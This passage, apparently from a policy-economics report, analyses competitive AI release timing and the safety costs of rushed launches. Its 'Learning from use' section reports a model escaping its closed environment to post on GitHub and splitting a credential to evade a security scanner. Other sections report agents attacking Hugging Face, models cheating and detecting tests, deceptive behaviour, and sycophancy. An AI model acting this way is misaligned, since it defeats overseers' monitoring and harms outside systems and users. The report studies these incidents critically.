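However, a winner could lose everything, and the probability rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules reward small departures from caution. In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two participants who play Safe throughout tie and get 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that participant wins outright, with a 10% risk of losing everything, and can expect about 99 units. But if both play Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7.

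Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added later, participants played Unsafe 64% of the time.

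The clearest other pattern among the 338 participants in the main analysis was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. But a comparable estimate that allowed for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others was less than half as large, and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Players also influence each other from the first round onwards, so one can't conclude that a single unsafe move caused the next.

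The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Participants who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe if both players had just played Safe, but even this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a participant had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggested the opposite: those who were ahead were more likely to play it again.

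Many participants in this experiment took the risk even though they bore all of it themselves. We would learn more about premature release from an experiment in which unsafe play hurt a third person. People might take even more risks if someone else bore the consequences, or they might hold back out of decency.

### Do AI releases come in clusters?

If labs race each other, their release dates might show it. Qi predicts that major models will come out close together, and finds the most striking confirmation in November 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.1, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Qi says these four releases fell within six days, but the dates in the same passage run from November 12 to November 24.

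The prediction that releases will cluster depends on the claim that both labs release at the early date. In Qi's model, however, the second lab would wait, so the two labs release far apart, at 0.38 and 2.40.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler showed that when three or more firms compete to adopt a technology, some can adopt it at the same time. Suppose a firm earns 440 a year while it alone has the technology, each earns 300 when two have it, and each earns 150 when three have it. The firms are so keen not to be third that they bring the second adoption forward. The first firm would then have little time alone with the technology, so paying extra to adopt earlier isn't worthwhile. By Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's formulas, two firms adopt together after 11 years, and the third adopts after 15.9.

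If each firm earns only 240 when two have the technology, coming second matters less and the adoption dates spread out to 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9. The first adoption therefore comes later when the dates cluster. If preemption caused the cluster of releases in November 2025, that would suggest those labs had little to gain from being the very first, which is a more reassuring conclusion than Qi's.

Some clusters will also happen by chance. Suppose four labs each release one major model a quarter, on random days. All four releases will fall within 12 days of each other in fewer than 1% of quarters, but the chance of this happening at least once in three years is about 10%. Two of the labs will release on the same day in about one quarter in fifteen. Labs now release more often, so coincidences should be more common. November 2025 was unusual enough to need some explanation, but someone looking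 for a cluster would pick that month.

The most notable coincidence of release dates in 2026 came in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody can train and test a model in a few hours, so OpenAI must have had its models nearly ready. It may have planned the same date independently, or held finished models until Anthropic moved. If it held them, the timing is evidence that OpenAI delayed its release rather than rushed it.

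Release dates can fall close together for other reasons. Labs may receive new chips at about the same time or aim for the same season of corporate buying. Governments have also begun to influence dates, as the US government did with GPT-5.6.

Qi also points to the shrinking gaps between one lab's models, from 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to 4 months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More competition could explain this, but so could more money and computing power, or a decision to release smaller improvements more often. Release dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they don't show how long a model was ready before it came out.

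### Racing without hidden information

Preemption, unlike signalling, does not require a lab to know something about itself that outsiders don't. In Qi's model, everyone knows exactly how good each lab's model is at every moment, and the labs still rush. Qi leaves hidden information about capabilities to later work, but economists have added it to models of other races, as in *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011).

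The two motives therefore call for different remedies. Independent testing could let a lab prove a model's quality without releasing it, but the lab would still lose customers if a rival released first. Weakening preemption requires either reducing what the first lab gains, for example by making it cheaper for companies to change suppliers, or preventing all labs from releasing early. Qi compares several policies of the second kind, including minimum standards and mandatory waiting periods.

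In practice, the motives of preempting rivals and signaling leadership overlap, because Qi counts reputation among the advantages of being first. Suppose 10 points of a first lab's 70% share come from customers who take an early release as proof of technical leadership. If an independent test gave them that proof instead, the share would fall to 60%. The first release would then come at time 0.72 instead of 0.38, and the model's quality would rise from 0.32 to 0.51. Better evidence about capabilities could therefore delay releases considerably, even in a market where preemption was the main problem.

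How a lab acts after a rival's release can help distinguish these motives. In a pure preemption race, the losing lab can slow down because it has no lead left to protect. A lab that wants to prove its strength has more reason to hurry, since investors are now comparing it with a newer model. OpenAI's "code red" came after Google had released Gemini 3, so although Qi treats it as evidence of preemption, it fits better with a wish to restore OpenAI's reputation or keep customers from leaving. The hurried launch of ChatGPT in 2022 looks more like preemption.

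The test is less reliable if the race never ends. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI companies may be competing to stay ahead indefinitely rather than to reach a finish line. A lab that has just lost one round might then hurry to be first in the next. Ruling that out would require knowing which model the lab was hurrying to finish.

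## What early AI releases have cost in safety

A lab that rushes a release may shorten its tests, publish its safety report late, let faults reach users, or overrule and lose the staff whose job is to object. Journalists, plaintiffs' lawyers and the labs themselves have documented cases of all four. In most of these cases a lab gave up some safeguard, but it is much harder to show that the release date harmed anyone.

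### Shortened tests

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first major model to go through the company's new protocol for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The Post reported that the team completed the tests in one week, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

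A representative of the team responsible for the tests confirmed this. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough for the tests. He had raised the problem with OpenAI's leaders in April, and they had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed, and booked human evaluators in several cities so they could start as soon as the model was ready. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

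The fallback plan gave the test results some influence over which version OpenAI launched, but it also made it easier to keep the launch date regardless of the results. The advisers who judge the results also had less time, and the team had to warn them of this in advance.

The rushed testing of GPT-4o may have done little harm to public safety. Staff expected the model to pass, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated it low on three of four catastrophic risks and medium on the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's rules allowed the release of a model with those ratings. Nothing made public since suggests that GPT-4o had a catastrophic ability that a longer test would have found. The known effect of the hurry is that OpenAI had weaker grounds for confidence in the model's safety at launch.

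OpenAI launched one day before Google's annual developer conference and has not explained why it chose that date. Launching a day earlier wins few customers but a lot of headlines, so the timing fits a wish to look like the leader better than a race for market share. However, the timing is the only evidence for that motive.

The next complaints concerned o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the Financial Times that they now had days for work that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). One person testing o3 called the change "reckless".

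| Model | Released | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for the catastrophic-risk tests |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, an outside tester, got an early version one week before release |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |

These figures exaggerate the decline somewhat, because the six months for GPT-4 include time OpenAI spent refining the model, while the week for GPT-4o covers only one set of tests. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests quicker. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

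Testers of GPT-4 needed two months to discover some of its worrying abilities. Automated testing helps most with dangers that testers already know how to look for. If a new model can do something dangerous that nobody has thought of, people may have to experiment with it for weeks before they find out, and a faster computer won't help them much.

METR tested o3 "in a relatively short time", with only simple software for carrying out tasks, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that o3 did not reach the company's "High" threshold for any of the three risks it tracks. The model may have been closer to a threshold than its scores suggested, though METR's remark doesn't show that the advisers were wrong.

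Sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Keeping pace could mean keeping customers or keeping a reputation. The timing is slight evidence against a wish to impress investors, because OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round just over two weeks before it released o3. A lab trying to impress investors would more likely have released the model before they agreed to put in money.

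Testing has sometimes improved from one release to the next. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the group's evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, "a big step forward". METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and found that the model often cheated on tests but probably wasn't hiding its abilities. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether METR's results could be misleading. OpenAI was facing the same competitors as in April, so competition doesn't always prevent a lab from giving outsiders better access.

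### Late safety reports

| Model or product | Released | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 |

When Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet, it published benchmark scores but no model card. In July 2023 it had promised the White House a safety report for every major public release that was more powerful than the best existing models. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted the model to British or American government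 testers. Google had labelled the model experimental, although it soon let anyone use it.

A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. If Google had finished testing, it could probably have written up the results in a few days, and it chose not to delay the launch to do so. Nobody has linked any injury to the three weeks without a report, and longer testing would not have made the report appear sooner.

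The delay still matters, because until the report appears, outsiders can't tell whether a lab has finished its tests or is still running them. Customers also can't see the results during the weeks when they are deciding whether to adopt the model. California now requires frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new model.

Google's motive here is entirely inferred. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Nolan and Kahn that labs which break such basic promises "are clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also blamed the pressure to be first. Neither worked at Google. Google's choice of what to publish on the first day is slightly better evidence, since it released benchmark scores showing how capable the model was but nothing comparable about its dangers.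 A company might do this because it cared most about looking capable, or because nobody had set a deadline for the safety report.

### Faults that reached users

Microsoft came unusually close to admitting that it wanted to show up a rival. In February 2023, it opened the chatbot in its new Bing search engine to people on a waiting list. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Microsoft also wanted customers, and told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue.

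Within days of its release, Microsoft's chatbot had threatened some users and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that long conversations could confuse the model and limited each one to five exchanges. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that faults like these would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. That seems unlikely in this case, because Roose's conversation lasted about two hours and Microsoft could have paid testers to talk to the chatbot for that long.

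The chatbot mostly embarrassed Microsoft. A fault in GPT-4o two years later was more worrying because it was harder to notice. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by that Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

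According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had started using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in training, which pushes a model towards answers that users rate highly. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the votes and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score used in training, which had been keeping flattery in check.

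Before the launch, the new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It went with the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The software developer and blogger Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thought this was OpenAI's biggest mistake.

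OpenAI needed either a test for flattery, which it has since added, or a manager willing to delay an update because experienced colleagues had doubts. Running the same trial for another month would not have helped, because it would only have collected more votes from people who enjoyed the flattery.

Signalling can't explain this release. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it can't have been meant to impress investors. The company also did not mention a rival's launch in its account of the release. Wanting to please existing users seems to have been enough reason to release it.

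About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody knows how many received bad advice during those few days, or how many acted on it.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly partly because its own customers had noticed the fault. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that market forces add to the legal pressure on firms to prevent accidents with their products, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that hurt other people. The quick withdrawal fits that argument, but customers' approval had also helped to cause the fault, so market forces worked both for and against safety.

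### What the lawsuits allege

By October 2026, OpenAI was facing dozens of private lawsuits over ChatGPT, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida was the first state to sue, in June, and eight more sued on October 14. The eight states say that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it had built stronger protections for young people than many competitors, that no system was perfect, and that policy should apply to the whole industry.

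The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is the most explicit about motive, blaming the harm on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes a passage from the complaint that accuses Altman of personally overruling safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private case, makes the same accusation and says he was responding to competition.

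| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week | An OpenAI representative confirmed it |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted longer | Florida and private plaintiffs allege it |
| OpenAI hurried GPT-4o because of competition | Private plaintiffs allege it; OpenAI has not explained the date |
| The April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter people | OpenAI admitted it |
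| ChatGPT contributed to suicides and shootings | Plaintiffs allege it, partly on the basis of chat records |

Even if every allegation is true, shortening the tests may not have caused the deaths. The tests that OpenAI compressed into a week were for catastrophic abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The families describe a chatbot that encouraged a distressed person over weeks or months, which a second week of the same tests would not have revealed.

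Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose case Florida cites, started using ChatGPT about four months after GPT-4o came out. He died by suicide in April 2025, about two weeks before the flattering update, so that update can't have been responsible. By then OpenAI had had eleven months to find and fix the original model's faults. If ChatGPT contributed to his death, as his parents allege, OpenAI's failure to fix those faults matters at least as much as the launch date.

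Testing GPT-4o in long conversations before its launch might have helped. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in such conversations. OpenAI had good reason to test for this, because Bing's chatbot had also gone wrong in long conversations more than a year before GPT-4o's launch. With a few extra weeks, testers could have played distressed users over many exchanges, or had another AI model do it.

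The courts may never have to decide whether OpenAI released GPT-4o too early. Florida is suing the company mainly under a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and could win by proving that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it knew otherwise, however long it had tested the model. A company that had tested for only a week could still defeat such a claim if it had been honest about the risks.

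California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over harm that began before any release. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with security holes, and noticed the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

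California blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. If California is right about the culture, rushing could have contributed to the attack, but a later release date would not have prevented it, because longer testing in the same environment would have given the agents more time to escape.

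### Overruled and departing staff

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the company's research on controlling AI much more capable than today's. Leike resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates.

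None of this shows that anyone left because of GPT-4o's launch. Saunders had left three months earlier, so the pattern he described must concern other products. Sutskever resigned in the same week as Leike, but he had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November and had reasons to leave unrelated to release dates. Leike complained about the company's priorities in general.

OpenAI broke up the team the two men had led and moved its members to other parts of the company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so the field kept his expertise, but OpenAI lost a senior person who was willing to object. His departure also complicates the idea that early releases help a lab recruit. A launch may impress engineers who want to work on the newest models but put off researchers who want time to check them. A lab that keeps losing those researchers will face less resistance to its next early release.

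In July 2026, several outside testers told Axios that they could not keep up. Lack of time was not their only problem. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, had been asked for a harder test of models' hacking skills, in which a model would have to find serious, unpublished security holes. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such holes for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier lab told him that its model could instead look for new holes on the open internet.

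The models are also getting harder to test. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, said that they increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, another month of testing might not reveal its bad behaviour.

The testers did not connect their complaints to a particular release, so it is impossible to say whether labs gave them too little time because they wanted to look like the leader, were competing for customers or were indifferent to testing. Because labs give access voluntarily, a lab in a hurry could leave testers short of time, whatever its reason.

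### Learning from use

Labs have a serious argument for releasing a model before they have tested everything, which is that some faults will appear only when people use it. In what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a lab gives a model to some users, fixes the faults that appear and then expands access. Independent testers accept part of this argument. After its work on o3, METR wrote that testing a model's capabilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

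OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the best example. OpenAI had built a model that could work on a problem for very long periods without help and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company let some staff use the model while monitoring them.

In one case, the model was told to work on a public contest to train a small language model faster, and to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. But the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its closed environment, then posted its results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so that the scanner never processed it whole.

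Earlier models usually gave up when they met obstacles like these, so OpenAI's tests did not cover what a more persistent model would do. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each action can seem harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

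This is strong evidence that more time with the old tests would not have been enough. But OpenAI learned all of it from limited use inside the company. If the model had been on general release, the same behaviour would have begun on customers' computers, before the new monitor existed. The episode supports a long period of restricted use before release, a stage that a lab in a hurry is tempted to shorten.

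Even restricted use was not fully contained. OpenAI quickly removed the post from GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries used it. This did no harm, but if the information had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back. Two days after OpenAI published its account, news outlets were reporting its admission that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The attack shows that keeping a model inside the company protects outsiders only if the company can contain it. It doesn't show that the new monitor failed, because those models were being tested without their usual safeguards.

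A general release has one advantage for finding faults: many more people use the model. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, and each person has ten conversations a week. A thousand testers would have only about a 10% chance of encountering it in a week. If 100,000 people had access, they would encounter it about ten times, and 500 million users would encounter it about 50,000 times. Expanding access from a thousand people to 100,000 therefore makes it almost certain that someone will find the fault, but expanding it to everyone after that mostly increases the number of people harmed.

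The calculation depends on people recognising and reporting the faults they encounter. In OpenAI's trial of the flattering update, the people who encountered the flattery liked it, and the company counted their approval as a reason to launch.

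## Showing capability without a general release

A lab can prove its strength without millions of users if it has evidence that investors, job candidates and rivals will believe. In the earlier example, being thought strong was worth 10, and a strong lab netted 8 by releasing early if weak labs would lose by copying it. Suppose an independent body offers to test unreleased models. The test costs a strong lab 1, and a weak lab can't pass it. The strong lab takes the test and nets 9 without releasing anything. Outsiders then assume that a lab without a pass is weak, so the weak lab has nothing to gain from an early release either.

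| | Strong lab nets | Weak lab nets | Harm to outsiders from each weak lab's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release, weak lab pays its full cost | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Early release, outsiders bear 8 of the 12 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Test that weak labs can't pass | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Test that weak labs can cheat on at a cost of 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If weak labs can cheat on the test, every lab passes, so a pass is worth only the average of 5. A strong lab would still prefer the test to a release that weak labs copy, but not to a release that sets it apart from weak labs.

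A test also has to persuade the right people. If it convinces only investors, whose opinion accounts for 6 of the 10, the strong lab nets 5 from the test and would rather release and get 8. Real substitutes for a release differ in how easily a lab can manipulate them and whom they convince.

### Outside benchmark scores

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, placed it first on its Intelligence Index with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Only selected cybersecurity defenders could use Carbon at that point, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and adjusted the safeguards. Developers, businesses and consumers got access on November 10, as *Gemini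 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced.

For 13 days, Google had independent evidence that its model was the best on the index, and it had not announced a release date that might have forced it to cut testing short. The short wait suggests that Google wanted customers as well as recognition. By November 18, Artificial Analysis reported, Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, had already edged past Carbon on the index. If a top score is beaten in three weeks, a lab that publishes one and then tests for three months may look behind by the time it releases the model.

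Artificial Analysis ran its own tests of Carbon for the index, so outsiders did not have to trust Google's figures. But they had to assume that customers would get the same model. Google measured Carbon's hacking abilities without safeguards, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, so a customer whose requests triggered the safeguards might see much weaker results.

A lab can make its model look better by training it on questions like those in the test, or by choosing a flattering comparison. On one coding test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the company's Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort with Carbon at medium effort. On one hacking test, the labs' scores come from different tasks. Anthropic states both facts, but a reader who looks only at the scores will miss them.

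An index also hides a model's weaknesses by averaging its test scores. Carbon came first overall but trailed several rivals on professional tasks, and it did worse than its predecessor on a test of how often models make up facts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the index may not apply directly to every use. The company also has to keep changing the tests; an earlier version of the index dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

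Benchmark scores are easy for investors and journalists to read, and they help software developers decide which models to try. They are less persuasive to large companies, which usually want to see how a model performs on their own work.

### Access for selected partners

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, calls this "an unusual step". Anthropic had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. Instead, it gave access to companies that maintain important software, so they could find and repair security holes before attackers had a comparable model.

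The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. These partners could test the model on their own software, and such tests are much harder to rig than a benchmark. Investors and large customers are likely to respect the partners' judgment, and labs want to recruit people like the partners' engineers.

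But Anthropic chose the partners, and some had reasons to praise the model. Amazon and Google had invested in the company, and any partner might have worried that criticizing the model in public would lose it access to the next one. Results that others could inspect were therefore better evidence than praise. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security holes in its Firefox browser. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish.

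Landolt and colleagues modelled what happens when defenders and attackers use the same AI model. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Suppose a defender needs six weeks with the new model and an attacker needs two. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has four weeks to do damage. If the defender gets it four weeks earlier, the patch is in place just as the attacker is ready.

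In their model, defenders did better when they got early access than when the lab released to everyone at once or to nobody. The result depends on a panel of language models' estimates of AI abilities, not on measured attacks. It also assumes that the lab counts defenders' losses as its own and weighs them against the cost of delay. A lab that bears little of the harm would give defenders a shorter head start. However, the lab can show investors its partners' results while it waits, which makes the delay less costly.

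### Results that anyone can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. It also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mills reported that an unreleased OpenAI model has helped with hundreds of other proofs.

A checked proof comes closest to the test in the worked example, because a lab can't fake a solution to a famous problem that its models can't solve. Mistaken claims were easier to make before such checks were common. In 2026, The Information's *AI Agenda* described how others had debunked a mathematical "discovery" made with ChatGPT the previous autumn. A theorem about waves is also of no use to criminals, so publishing it carries almost no risk of misuse.

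A lab can still use a proof to exaggerate its model's ability. A lab that publishes ten proofs may have tried ten problems or five thousand. Checking a proof by computer confirms that it is correct, but doesn't show how much the lab's mathematicians helped or how much computing power the lab used. A lab could answer these doubts by naming the problems in advance and reporting every failure.

Proofs should impress researchers most, because researchers can judge how hard a problem was. That makes proofs useful for recruiting and likely to alarm competitors. But a bank can learn very little from them about whether the model can answer questions from the bank's customers, so a lab that needs sales will still want to release something.

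### Private demonstrations

A lab can also invite investors to see an unreleased model. If the lab chooses the tasks, it can rehearse them and leave out whatever the model does badly. The demonstration is much more convincing if the investors bring their own tasks and an engineer who can judge the answers.

A private demonstration persuades only the people who see it, unless they tell others. In July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, The Information reported an extremely positive reaction from at least one person who had used it. OpenAI had been under pressure to show that the model was a major advance. One anonymous user's praise is weak evidence, especially if the lab chose who could try the model.

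Private demonstrations also become less useful once a company goes public. US rules generally forbid a listed company from giving important news only to selected shareholders, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic has been subject to these rules since its November listing, which has given it more reason to impress investors with something everyone can see, such as a proof, a benchmark score or a release.

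### Holding back as a signal

So far the hidden quality has been capability. A lab may also want to prove that it is careful, and one way is to give up something that a careless lab would keep. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined this in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It sorted signals by how the sender pays for them, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the same four kinds of cost:

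| Kind of cost | When a lab pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to stop at a certain level of danger |
| Sunk | At the start, whatever happens later | Building a laboratory for safety tests |
| Instalment | Repeatedly, for as long as it holds back | Sales lost each week a model is late |
| Reducible | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Research that makes models safer and later easier to sell |

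CSET's main example of an AI company accepting such a cost was Anthropic, which had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until others had released similar chatbots. CSET classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and thought it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

In a podcast that NDTV reported on in 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race. He said that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost the company the lead in consumer AI. He thought the world had gained a few months.

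The gain may have been smaller than that. OpenAI reportedly hurried to launch ChatGPT because it had heard about Anthropic's chatbot. If so, the unreleased Claude helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid. The delay was also a poor signal at the time, because few outsiders knew that Anthropic had anything to release. It became persuasive later, once people could see how good Claude was and how much money ChatGPT made.

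In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties they describe also apply to labs.

One problem with relying on past restraint is that the reward for breaking a promise may grow. A country that is harmless today may behave differently once AI has made it much stronger, and an aggressive country could pretend to be restrained until then. Similarly, Anthropic held back a chatbot in 2022, when nobody knew what one would be worth, so that decision is only weak evidence of what it would do with a model worth tens of billions of dollars.

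Intentions may also change when new people take over or the same people change their minds. By August 2026 several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended its testing of o3 the year before. An outsider who had trusted OpenAI because of them would have needed a new reason to trust it.

### OpenAI's pause and its cancelled model

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "critical". Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts the pause with Anthropic's statement days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

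The policy was meant to constrain OpenAI, and this time the company acted on it. But such a policy constrains a lab only if the lab would lose something by changing it as well as by breaking it, and OpenAI was rewriting its policy at the same time. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

The longer OpenAI held Astra back, the more it gave up, but the pause was short. The company said from the beginning that it would eventually release Astra, and it did so in September. Afterwards, the UK AI Security Institute found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Outsiders can't tell from this finding whether the pause made Astra much safer or only a little.

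On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive people and exceed its instructions. The news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

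This decision cost OpenAI more than the pause, since it gave up a product and not only a few weeks of sales. Still, OpenAI could recover part of the cost. It planned to build later models on the same base model, so most of the training was not wasted, and it was still selling GPT-6 Astra. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A small lab with one model and no other income would have given up far more by making the same choice, and would have sent a stronger signal.

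Outsiders also could not check the reason for the halt. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The model may have had slight flaws that failed a strict standard, or it may have been so bad that it failed even a lax one.

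A lab's restraint may appeal to researchers as well as investors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If he is right, a lab can delay a release to keep staff, much as it can release a model to attract them.

### Is "too dangerous to release" an advertisement?

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about the dangers of AI can be sincere and still help sell the technology. He writes that if AI could wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf."

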